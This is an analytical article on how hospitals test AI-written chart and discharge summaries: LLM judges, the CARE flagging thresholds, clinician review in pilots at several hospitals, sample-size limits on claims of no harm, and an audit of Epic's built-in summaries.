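*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose agreement rates it compared, judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Their values ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Correcting for chance makes a large difference when most items belong to one category, as they do when most statements are correct. The 94% agreement at Duke corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.5.

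The experts chosen for comparison also affect the result. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. The reviewed studies cover subjects from counselling to medical image quality, so their median is a poor guide to how well a judge will do on chart summaries.

The audit by Pakull and colleagues is closer to hospital work, and its results are less encouraging. They tested six openly available models on German clinical texts, including report summaries, nursing summaries and letters to patients. Replacing the expert panel with a judge chosen for its good match with the experts still changed 57.2% of the ratings. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, because experts also differ from one another. On the nursing summaries, most judges were about as close to the panel's median as individual experts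 were, but on the report summaries all the judges were further from it.

More worryingly, the judge gave both kinds of summary higher marks than the experts did for accuracy and lower marks for thoroughness. In a separate test, judges had to find errors in patient letters. The best combination of model and prompt missed about 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical, but raised many false alarms. The worst missed 87%. Pakull and colleagues conclude that these judges can select texts for experts to review but should not work alone. They did not test commercial models such as those used in the Duke and PDSQI-9 studies, which may do better.

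Li and colleagues warn that models from the same family can have the same gaps in knowledge, so a judge may miss errors made by a summariser from its own family. Scout and its judge both ran on OpenAI's GPT models. A hospital could use a judge from a different company, although models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

### Setting the alarm threshold with CARE

Some automated judges score each sentence and flag those that fall below a threshold. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose that threshold so that the risk of missing an error has a statistical limit.

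The method starts with a calibration set of records and summaries whose errors are already labelled. In the paper, GPT-5 supplied the labels. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then judges each summary sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. These verdicts count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and CARE flags any sentence whose average is at or below a threshold. A higher threshold produces more flags and fewer missed errors.

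CARE chooses the lowest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *n* is the number of calibration documents, *k* is the number with at least one unsupported sentence that escaped a flag, and *α* is the risk the hospital accepts. With 350 documents and a limit of 15%, *k* can be at most 51, because 52/351 is 14.8%. The extra one in the numerator treats the next, unseen document as a failure. This makes the limit apply to new documents as well as to those in the calibration set.

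CARE also looks for omissions by scoring every sentence of the source for its importance and for whether the summary covers it. It applies a threshold to each score and flags sentences that seem both important and missing. The two thresholds have to be chosen together. When the researchers fixed the importance threshold first and then added the other, CARE left 19% to 50% of omissions unflagged, over the 15% limit. It therefore tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most sentences, and stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test. From the pairs that passed, it uses the one that flags the fewest. The hospital can then be 95% confident that, on average, CARE leaves no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged.

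The average miss rates stayed below the limit on all five text collections in the study, but the doctor may still have a lot to read. In one hospital collection with long records, CARE flagged about 236 of 359 source sentences per patient, or two-thirds of the text the summary was meant to spare the doctor. This is partly because GPT-5 labelled 61% of the source sentences in that collection as important omissions, or roughly 219 sentences for a summary of about 36 sentences. No useful summary could include them all, so this definition of an omission seems too broad for long records.

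Bedi and colleagues also tried CARE with three clinicians, who completed 75 reviews. The share of omissions that either the clinician or the software highlighted rose from 50% to 79%, and reviews took no longer. But the share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50% to 60%, which may be due to chance (p = 0.08). The edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without CARE, according to an automated check. It is unclear whether the extra flags led to better summaries.

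### When the guarantee fails

CARE's guarantee holds only if new records resemble the calibration records. Bedi and colleagues found the guarantee less reliable when they applied thresholds to another type of document, or to documents of a different length, without recalibrating. The guarantee is also an average, so the judge can do badly for one group of patients even when the guarantee holds overall.

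In an invented example, CARE misses an unsupported sentence in 10% of short records and 30% of long ones. If a fifth of the records are long, the overall rate is 14% and the hospital meets its 15% limit, although patients with long records are much less protected. If notes then grow until half the records are long, the overall rate rises to 20% and the guarantee no longer holds, even though neither the summariser nor the judge has changed.

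Wrong labels can undermine CARE too. It limits the risk of missing errors labelled by GPT-5, but a doctor may not agree with those labels. On a set of 15 consultations, the share of omissions that CARE left unflagged was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. The researchers also added artificial mistakes to the labels for unsupported sentences. When these coincided with the judge's mistakes, the rate of documents with a missed error rose to as much as 27%. A hospital can avoid relying on GPT-5 by having its own clinicians label the calibration set. At a 15% limit, CARE needs at least 19 documents to set the omission thresholds, and more documents reduce unnecessary flags.

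### Revalidating the judge

A judge needs new tests for the same reasons as a summariser, since it is also a language model with a prompt. Small edits to the prompt can have large effects. Pakull and colleagues found that adding detailed rules moved every model's marks further from the experts'. When they added worked examples instead, one model's detection rate for errors in patient letters rose by 17 percentage points and another's fell by 15.

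If only the judge changes, the hospital can run the old and new versions on a reference set of summaries with experts' verdicts on each statement, then compare how many errors each catches and how many false alarms it raises. The set must contain enough errors for a meaningful comparison, and Duke's five hand-checked outputs had too few. Staff can add errors deliberately, such as listing a stopped drug as current or placing a tumour in the wrong breast, although these may be easier to catch than natural ones.

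A new summariser requires a new reference set, because the old one contains only the previous model's summaries. The new model may paraphrase more freely and set off more false alarms, or it may make errors that the judge tends to miss. Experts therefore need to check a sample of the statements the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed. If they check 300 randomly chosen passed statements and find no errors, the share of passed statements that contain errors is probably below about 1%.

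Fresh samples are also necessary when the notes change. If cardiologists start to record stopped drugs in the middle of long paragraphs, the judge may fail to retrieve those entries and raise alarms about correct summaries. The summariser and the judge may also both miss that a drug was stopped, so an incorrect "on apixaban" passes without an alarm.

Under Duke's plan, experts review each new use of Scout and samples of its live output, and add their verdicts to a reference set. The team uses that set to calibrate the automated judge and to retest Scout when the model or prompt changes. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), which helped develop Scout, also provides a worksheet for human reviewers. DIHI's *Playbook Appendix of Tools* recommends the worksheet for checks before a wider rollout and for tracking quality over time.

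Pakull and colleagues suggest storing the judge's model, prompt, random seed and time of use with every verdict. If a hospital's alarms double, it can then check whether the judge changed beforehand.

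## Discharge summaries in hospital pilots: what clinician review catches

Most hospitals rely on the clinician who signs a document to correct it, even where an automated judge flags suspicious statements. Discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital and what they need to do, are a good place to see how well this works. Several hospitals have tested AI drafts of them. The systems mostly write the "hospital course", the account of the stay from admission to discharge.

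### Less editing but more errors at NYU Langone

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had a hospital course written by physicians at the time and a draft from Epic's tool. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited these texts without knowing which came from the AI. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit, and were asked to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of "confabulations", meaning both hallucinations and inaccuracies.

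The residents changed 31.5% of the average AI draft and 44.8% of the average physician's text. Each share is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. Part of the gap arises because the AI drafts were longer, averaging 282 words against 226 for the physicians' texts. The residents changed 617 characters in the average AI draft and 782 in the average physician's text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

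Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions in pairs. They also did not know the origin of each text, and two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They found the edited AI drafts more complete than the physicians' versions and about as concise and cohesive. But they judged the physician's version freer of confabulations in 52 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and rated the two equal in the other 129. The advantage was slight in 43 of the 52, and the attending physicians attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Nobody assessed whether the errors could have harmed a patient.

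All these errors remained after a doctor's edit. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, William Small warns that AI can convince clinicians that its text is correct. But nobody counted the errors before editing, so the study does not prove that automation bias was the cause. The residents may have trusted the AI drafts too much, or the drafts may have contained more errors to begin with.

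The residents also did not know the patients. Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that this and the ten-minute limit may have made subtle errors harder to detect. A doctor who has treated someone for a week would probably notice more, but doctors sometimes have to prepare discharge summaries for patients whose care they have only just taken over.

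The models in this study, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023. They accepted so little text that the software first had to summarise each note, then each day, and then the changes from one day to the next. The draft was therefore a summary of summaries, and it often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can read the notes from a whole hospital stay at once, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to current tools. Its finding about review may be more relevant to them, since doctors are still short of time.

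After the study, NYU Langone and Epic added a link from each fact in a draft to its source note, so doctors who choose to check a statement can do so faster. The links should expose an invented appointment, but a link to an outdated note can mislead a doctor as easily as it can mislead an automated judge. The links also don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no text to link. NYU Langone plans a randomised trial of how the tool affects note quality and the time doctors spend charting.

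### What reviewers found in unedited drafts

Three later studies rated drafts before anyone had edited them. Their results show how many errors a reviewing doctor would have to find.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which doctors rated drafts about their own patients. The drafts came from MedAgentBrief, a tool that Stanford's researchers built, and the results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. From August to October 2025, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received drafts by email every morning and could use or ignore them. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a first draft, revised it against the other notes in date order and added citations.

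They also gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts and a likelihood of moderate harm in one, and they reported no severe harm. That leaves 11 with potential for mild harm. (Stanford's article says 21, but the total would then be 110.)

In the moderate case, according to the draft, the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The draft omitted that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later decided that the draft posed no risk, so ratings of harm depend a good deal on who makes them.

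Stanford's pilot had no physician-written summaries for comparison. The physicians judged each draft by what they knew of the patient, so they could notice facts missing from both the notes and the draft. But they could not report errors they overlooked, and the pilot did not measure errors left in the signed summaries. The feedback was also selective, since physicians rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not. If they discarded the worst drafts without comment, the true error rates were higher than the reported rates.

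At Imperial College Healthcare in London, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*) asked four resident physicians to pick 52 cases from patients they had treated. The team developed its GPT-4 prompt on 43 of the cases and kept nine for the final test. One resident checked each of the nine drafts against the notes and rated it, which took about ten minutes. Reviewers would have signed eight of the drafts, five of them only after minor changes, and considered the clinical summary accurate in seven. They rated eight drafts as carrying no risk or minor risk, and none as high-risk.

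The four residents had helped design the prompt, so they were not independent judges. They also checked the drafts against the selected notes, not the full record, so they could have missed important information in the nursing notes and other entries the team had removed. In three of the nine cases, the reviewer would have needed to ask the treating team because the notes did not contain enough information. Residents would refuse to sign one of the nine drafts, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 2% to 43%.

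The Dutch study was much larger, but its reviewers could not see the patients' records. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week in April 2025 at the University Medical Centre in Groningen. One summary in each pair came from a physician and the other, unedited, from Epic's tool, which then ran on GPT-4o. Two of eight clinicians reviewed each pair, scoring the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

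The AI's and the physicians' summaries had the same median total score and the same median score for correctness (5). The AI's scored lower for completeness (4.5 against 5) and higher for conciseness (5 against 4.5). Both clinicians said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries in routine care, but only 85.3% of the AI's. They both rejected nine AI summaries and none of the physicians'. Of the twenty AI summaries that scored 2 or less for completeness, ten lacked the clinical course and nine lacked the management plan.

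The raters noted no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence because they could not open the patient records, and without the record an invented endoscopy appointment looks as plausible as a real one. They could notice a statement that made no medical sense or disagreed with the physician's version. Nobody rated harm, and the closest measure was a question about trust. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read discharge summaries without the hospital record. This makes the test realistic, but it also means that a family doctor is unlikely to catch an error the hospital missed.

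### What changes when a physician edits the draft

To see what review adds, researchers need to compare drafts before and after editing. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, which reports a small randomised trial of 21 physicians in Kyoto University Hospital's eye department. Seventeen completed the trial. The other four dropped out before they knew their group, so using the AI was not why they left.

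Each physician wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Eight physicians edited drafts from CocktailAI, a product the department had developed with a company. CocktailAI used a small Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, to fill in a template. The other nine started from the same template without AI. Eye specialists who did not know which group each document came from then scored the physicians' documents and the unedited drafts from 0 to 10.

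| Document | Unedited AI draft | Physician without AI | AI draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Editing raised the scores considerably, by 1.8 points for the summaries and 2.7 for the letters. The edited drafts also scored higher than the documents physicians wrote without AI. This difference was statistically significant for the letters but not for the discharge summaries (p = 0.12). With AI, physicians spent about a minute less on a summary and nearly a minute more on a letter, but neither difference was significant.

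The specialists also rated how likely and how severe any harm would be, and the unedited drafts did about as well as the physicians' own documents. Only one specialist scored each case, so nobody could check how much the ratings depended on the rater. Two of the specialists had written the simulated records, which should have helped them spot omissions. But because the records were simulated, the trial could not reveal problems that arise in real records, such as forty old notes that contradict a new one.

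Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tracked what happened to individual errors when physicians edited a model's drafts. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. An hour later, they edited drafts for the same cases written by a small model that the hospital had trained. The 50 drafts contained one confabulation, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, but the least experienced left it in.

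Omissions were harder to judge. Six drafts left something out, and in 21 of 36 instances the notes physicians wrote without AI omitted the same item. Song and colleagues take this to mean that the items were unimportant. But physicians and the model may tend to omit the same things, in which case review would do little to catch these omissions.

The edited notes were closer to the AI draft than to the note the same physician had written alone, with word overlap scores of 0.83 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. A draft shapes the final text even when a doctor is free to change it. Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, but the physicians had worked on the same cases an hour earlier, which probably made them faster and better at noticing errors such as an invented splint.

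### Why the results differ

The Kyoto physicians improved their drafts, while NYU Langone's residents left more errors in the AI drafts than in the physicians' texts. These results are compatible because editing can improve a draft without removing all its errors. The conditions also differed, as the Kyoto physicians worked at their own pace on simulated records, while the NYU Langone residents had three minutes to edit an account of a real hospital stay.

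The reassuring results are mostly about overall quality, and the worrying ones are about particular errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The AI's summaries matched the physicians' for overall quality but contained more errors, mainly omissions, and were rated higher for potential harm.

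Reviewers' findings also depend on what they can see. Attending physicians at NYU Langone read each record for ten minutes and found a difference in accuracy, while raters in Groningen, who had no records, found no difference. The Groningen study used GPT-4o, which is newer than the models in the NYU Langone study, so better drafts may explain some of this, but the two studies cannot show how much.

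Review works best when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI documentation tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors checking a dictated note can often remember the consultation, but to check a summary of a week's notes by several colleagues, they have to look things up.

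Experience only partly protects clinicians against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

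The mammogram experiment suggests a problem even for more accurate summarisers. A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct drafts has good reason to trust the next one, and may be less likely to notice when a model update introduces a new kind of error. The comparison is limited, because reading a mammogram is a different task from checking a summary and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

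Many clinicians also admit that they don't check everything. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the AI's texts line by line, although 36 of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). Most used ChatGPT, not a tool built into the record system, so habits may differ where a hospital supplies the software and training.

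Suppose a line-by-line check finds 90% of errors, but doctors check only 70% of drafts this way and find nothing in the rest. They then catch 0.7 × 90%, or 63%, of all errors, and the other 37% end up in signed documents.

### What zero harms in a small pilot can exclude

If a pilot finds no serious harm in a random sample of *n* summaries, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. The pilot therefore has not shown that serious harm is rare. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. If a share *p* of all summaries is harmful, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

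The last column of the table applies the limit to a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year.

| Summaries checked, none harmful | Highest compatible rate | Harmful summaries a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | about 5,700 |
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

(For nine summaries the table gives the exact figure, because the rule of three is too rough for so small a sample.)

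Imperial had no high-risk ratings in nine drafts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. Stanford found no severe harm in 100 drafts, which is compatible with a rate as high as 3%. The true rates may be far lower, but these pilots were too small to show it. If Stanford's antibiotic case counts as moderate harm, that single event raises the upper limit for moderate harm to about 4.7%.

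These limits assume that the sample is random, which it wasn't in either pilot, and that reviewers recognise every harmful summary. If they recognise only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). In Groningen, finding no hallucinations in 292 summaries would put the upper limit at about 1% if the raters could recognise every hallucination, and at about 5% if they could recognise only one in five without the record.

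Kyoto's 48 unedited discharge summaries covered only six simulated patients. Repeated drafts of the same case add little, because a fault that appears only in unusual records could show up only if one of those six records was unusual.

### What to record from the first day

A hospital can tell whether review has got worse after a model update only if it knows how well review worked before. It should therefore keep every draft, the signed version and the name of the model that produced the draft, and log how long clinicians spend on each review. It can then track the share of text that clinicians edit and the errors that remain after signature.

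Software can calculate the share of text edited for every summary, using NYU Langone's formula, but that figure is a weak indicator of safety on its own. Changing "on apixaban" to "off apixaban" takes two single-character edits, or 0.1% of a 2,000-character draft, while moving a harmless paragraph can take hundreds. Small and colleagues also measured how much the meaning of each text changed, but they have not yet established how large a change matters clinically.

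Many edits add information or change the style rather than correct the AI's mistakes. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied edits to 30,000 notes drafted by an AI scribe from Abridge, where several of them work. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained information that the model's input did not support, such as something the doctor knew but had not said aloud. A hospital should have someone sort a sample of edits into corrections, new information and matters of taste. If the amount of new information grows while the model stays the same, the cause may be that the notes have become less complete.

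To measure the errors that remain after doctors sign the summaries, reviewers who did not edit them need to check a random sample, along with the stored drafts, against the full records. Suppose they find 40 errors in the drafts and ten remain in the signed versions, so the doctors caught 75%. After a model update, the drafts in a sample of the same size contain only 20 errors, but ten again remain after signature. Patients are no safer, because doctors now catch only half of the errors. A hospital that checked only the drafts would have recorded an improvement. Reviewers should also count errors that the doctors introduced.

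This measure takes the most clinician time of the three. Imperial's residents needed ten minutes per case. At that rate, reviewing 50 summaries a month would take more than eight hours, and checking both versions would take longer. A hospital could review more summaries in the weeks after an update and fewer at other times. The number it needs to compare two model versions fairly depends on how small a difference it wants to detect.

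Time spent should come from the record system's logs, because doctors' own estimates are unreliable. Stanford's physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but the logs showed about three at best. Stanford suggests this was because correcting a draft felt like less work than writing one. The physicians' burnout scores did fall, so the tool may have helped them in ways the logs do not record. A drop in editing time is as ambiguous as a drop in the number of edits, so the logs could also include how often doctors open the linked source notes, which is more direct evidence of checking.

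The amount of editing and the number of errors that remain after review are most useful when considered together. If doctors edit less and fewer errors remain, the drafts have probably improved. If they edit less and more errors remain, they are probably relying on the drafts too much, or the new errors are harder to notice. If they edit more and the number of remaining errors stays steady, this suggests that they are making up for worse drafts or less detailed notes, which takes time and may not last.

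Stanford kept MedAgentBrief in routine use for six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 in favour of a similar tool from its record-system supplier. Stanford's researchers plan to develop a system for evaluating vendors' AI tools.

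## Epic's built-in chart summaries: an audit across seven hospitals

When a hospital switches to its record supplier's summariser, as Stanford did for discharge summaries, the supplier chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides when to change them. The hospital can still examine the summaries. Bodanki and colleagues examined Epic's inpatient summaries in a health system with seven hospitals and posted a preprint in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their figures, but its headline overstates the evidence.

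### A feature that comes with the record system

Bodanki and colleagues audited Epic's Inpatient Insights, which analyses recent data on a hospital patient and highlights important updates, according to the company's *AI for Clinicians*. Most of the other evidence concerns a separate Epic tool that summarises earlier notes for clinicians preparing for an outpatient visit.

Epic reports that clinicians were using its summaries more than 16 million times a month by February 2026. Heymann (2026), of the market-analysis firm Galen Growth, notes that nobody has audited this figure. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) puts the February figure at nearly three times that of November 2025, which implies about 5.5 million uses a month in November. According to slides from the University of Texas System (2025), 374 Epic customers were using some form of generative AI by May 2025.

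Epic's figure of 16 million uses a month may include summaries that clinicians never interacted with. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the software generated summaries automatically and clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of them. If Epic counts every generated summary, and clinicians elsewhere behave as they did at UCLA, they interact with about 2.3 million summaries a month.

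Idem Labs also estimates that 70% to 80% of AI deployments are features that come with the record system's contract and are active by default. A hospital that buys a separate product will usually ask for test results before it signs. A feature that is already in the contract gives nobody an obvious occasion to ask. (Idem Labs is arguing for outside evaluation, and its estimate helps that argument.)

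### Why a summary may use 6% of the notes

Bodanki and colleagues collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. On average, a summary used 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Epic may have intended a low share, although Yesil Science calls it cherry-picking. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*, Brad Fox, Epic's director of clinical informatics, says that summaries help clinicians understand what has happened since they last saw the patient. If 29 of a patient's 500 notes came from the current admission, a tool that read exactly those 29 would have used 5.8%.

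A limit on input could produce a similar figure. The outpatient tool is limited to 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to a copy of UCLA's trial registration on Syfrah (2026). In the median Wisconsin emergency chart of 2022, 24,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words) would be about 7% of the text, and 30 notes would be about 8% of the notes. If the inpatient feature has a similar limit, it could not have used much more of a long record than it did.

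UCLA's limit of 4,000 words seems small for 2026. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Epic's tool that the University of California, San Diego tested in 2024, which could handle 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Four thousand words of clinical notes come to between 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, so they would have fitted even in that older version. GPT-5.1, which Kahl and colleagues mention for comparison, accepts 400,000 tokens. They also warn that longer inputs cost more, take longer and sometimes confuse the model, so a higher limit would not necessarily produce better summaries.

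Limiting a summary to the current admission can be a bad choice for some patients, even when it is deliberate. If the woman who stopped apixaban on 3 March goes into hospital in April with a broken wrist, a summary of that admission will leave out the stopped drug unless somebody on the ward has written it down again. Unless her doctor can see that the summary covers only the last few days, they may take it for a summary of the whole chart and not know to look further back.

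We can't tell from the share of notes used how often a summary misses a fact because the tool skipped a note, since 2% of the notes may be enough for one patient and 60% may be too few for another. To find out, clinicians would have to check a sample of summaries against the full charts and record whether each missing fact came from a note the tool had skipped.

### What a detector tested on five summaries can establish

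The 11.79% figure comes from a detector that checks facts one at a time, much as Duke's judge does. Bodanki and colleagues developed it on 30 summaries, then compared it with physicians on five others, where the detector and the physicians agreed on 286 of 295 facts (96.95%). In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

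The nine disagreements leave the true rate uncertain. If all nine were false alarms, and the detector made such mistakes equally often in the other summaries, the true rate would be about 8.7%. If all nine were errors that the detector missed, it would be about 14.8%. Because nine is also a small number to extrapolate from, the disagreement rate could be as high as 5.7% at the usual 95% confidence level, which widens the range to about 6–17%.

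Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 295 facts as if each came from a different patient, when they came from only five summaries. A detector that performs poorly on intensive care notes, for example, will make the same kind of mistake many times in one summary and not at all in the next. Five summaries are also too few to represent the wards of seven hospitals.

At Duke, most flags from a judge with 94% agreement were false. That is less likely here, because the detector flagged far more facts than it got wrong in the test. If it flagged the five test summaries at the same rate as the rest, it raised about 35 flags, and at least 26 of them were correct. But if those five summaries were unusually good and received only a dozen flags, most of the flags could have been false. Physicians could find out by checking a random sample of the roughly 4,770 flags from the main run. A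 sample of 300 would let them estimate the share of correct flags to within about five or six percentage points.

Some of the flagged statements may be inaccuracies copied from outdated notes, or true facts whose source the detector missed, so the AI may have fabricated fewer than the nearly one in eight clinical facts that Yesil Science reports. In that figure, a wrong appointment time also counts as much as a wrong anticoagulant.

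Other studies report much lower rates. Kahl and colleagues cite a study of 450 clinical notes with a hallucination rate of 1.47%, an eighth of the seven-hospital figure. In their own San Diego study, physicians commented on 147 summaries and complained of hallucinated or erroneous information five times. That count is almost certainly too low, since the physicians reported only what they happened to notice, while the detector in the seven-hospital audit examined every fact. The San Diego study also tested a different Epic tool with an older model. Still, I would not expect differences in the tools to account for all of the gap between seven flags per summary and one complaint per 29 summaries.

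### The same chart, two different summaries

Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries. Only 32.7% of the pairs were identical in wording and 37.9% in meaning, so the meaning changed in about 62%. Summaries with identical wording presumably have the same meaning, so only about 5% of pairs differed in wording alone.

This may be less serious than it sounds. A summary has about 60 facts, and one difference may be enough to make a pair count as different. If each fact independently has a 98.4% chance of staying the same, the chance that all 60 stay the same is 0.984⁶⁰, or 38%. The result is therefore consistent with a tool that changes one fact in a typical summary, but it is equally consistent with a tool that makes large changes to most summaries. Some changes may also be correct, because ward staff write notes all day and a summary generated after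 a new note should differ from the one before it.

This variation makes it harder to compare summaries from before and after a model update. Suppose a hospital stores one summary for each of 100 test records, repeats the test after an update and finds that 62 summaries have changed in meaning. If the tool varies as much as it did in this audit, the hospital should expect the same result without an update. Even 75 changed summaries would be only just distinguishable from chance variation. The hospital first needs to run the old version at least twice on the same records to measure how much its summaries vary. It should then compare the number and seriousness of errors, since a new version may word everything differently and be just as accurate.

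An error can also appear in some runs and not in others. Suppose the tool writes "on apixaban" for our patient in one run out of five. A hospital that tests her record once before an update and once afterwards has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of seeing a correct line become wrong, even if the update doesn't affect this error rate, and the same chance of seeing an apparent repair. Five runs of one version give a 67% chance of seeing the error at least once, and ten runs give an 89% chance. Few hospitals can run every record ten times, but they could do this for a dozen records in which a mistake would be dangerous.

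### Omissions at San Diego, and a study that was not from the Mayo Clinic

The seven-hospital detector, like Duke's judge, is little help with omissions, but San Diego's test offers some evidence on them. In August and September 2024, before the hospital gave staff the outpatient tool, six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians tried it on recent patient records in a test environment. They complained of missing information 46 times, far more often than of hallucinations or other errors. Another 27 comments were about technical limits, including one from a physician who could fit only two notes into the tool.

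Room for more notes would not have prevented every omission. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although a note it covered mentioned this. Kahl and colleagues suspect that Epic's prompt was partly responsible, because an emergency physician needs different facts from a family doctor. Every specialty had to use the same prompt, and the hospital could not adapt it.

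One of the five errors concerned a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. According to the physician's comment, the stenosis was severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. The paper's discussion reverses the two. The physician's version is more worrying, because a doctor who thinks a severe stenosis is moderate may delay treatment.

These are counts of comments from volunteers, so they don't give the share of summaries with an omission. Heymann advises health systems to treat a different figure as the one that matters most, but it comes from a study of AI scribes, not chart summaries. He describes it as an error rate of about 26% in AI chart summaries, from a "Mayo Clinic five-platform study". The researchers work in Oregon and Washington, DC, and the connection with the Mayo Clinic is that one of its journals published the paper.

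For that study, *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five scribes. Clinical experts had listed the key elements a good note on each consultation should contain. On average, the scribes omitted or misreported 26.3% of these elements, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. The four commercial products averaged 21.3%, but one free product got 46.1% wrong, which raised the overall average.

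None of these percentages can be used as the error rate of Epic's summaries, because turning a 13-minute conversation into a note is a different task from condensing years of notes into a paragraph. The study's method is useful to hospitals because the experts wrote their lists in advance, which let the graders count omissions as easily as false statements. Clinicians would learn more about the danger of using 5.8% of the notes by doing the same for even 50 charts at the seven hospitals than by running another 40,000 automated checks.

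### What clinicians do with the summaries

The seven-hospital audit included a survey of clinicians, in which 97.8% found the tool easy to use, 46.1% said they used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. In the same survey, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on a summary with little verification. That figure is alarmingly high if anything like one fact in nine lacks support in the record, though Yesil Science reads it as a sign of distrust.

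UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial of the outpatient tool (NCT07438743), which UCLA ran before offering the tool to all its clinicians. The team assigned 284 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants either to have the tool for 90 days or to work as usual. They balanced the two groups for number of AI scribe users, workload and time spent reading charts.

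*Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports results that Chin and colleagues posted in August 2026. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per encounter and lowered clinicians' ratings of their workload by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale. Burnout scores fell slightly. Of the users, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations, and the share who would not recommend it was 22 percentage points higher than the share who would.

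Clinicians who used the tool reported a lower workload but saved no time, which is odd, especially since they ignored most of what it wrote. Reading a chart may feel easier after a short introduction. But participants knew which group they were in and rated their own workload, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

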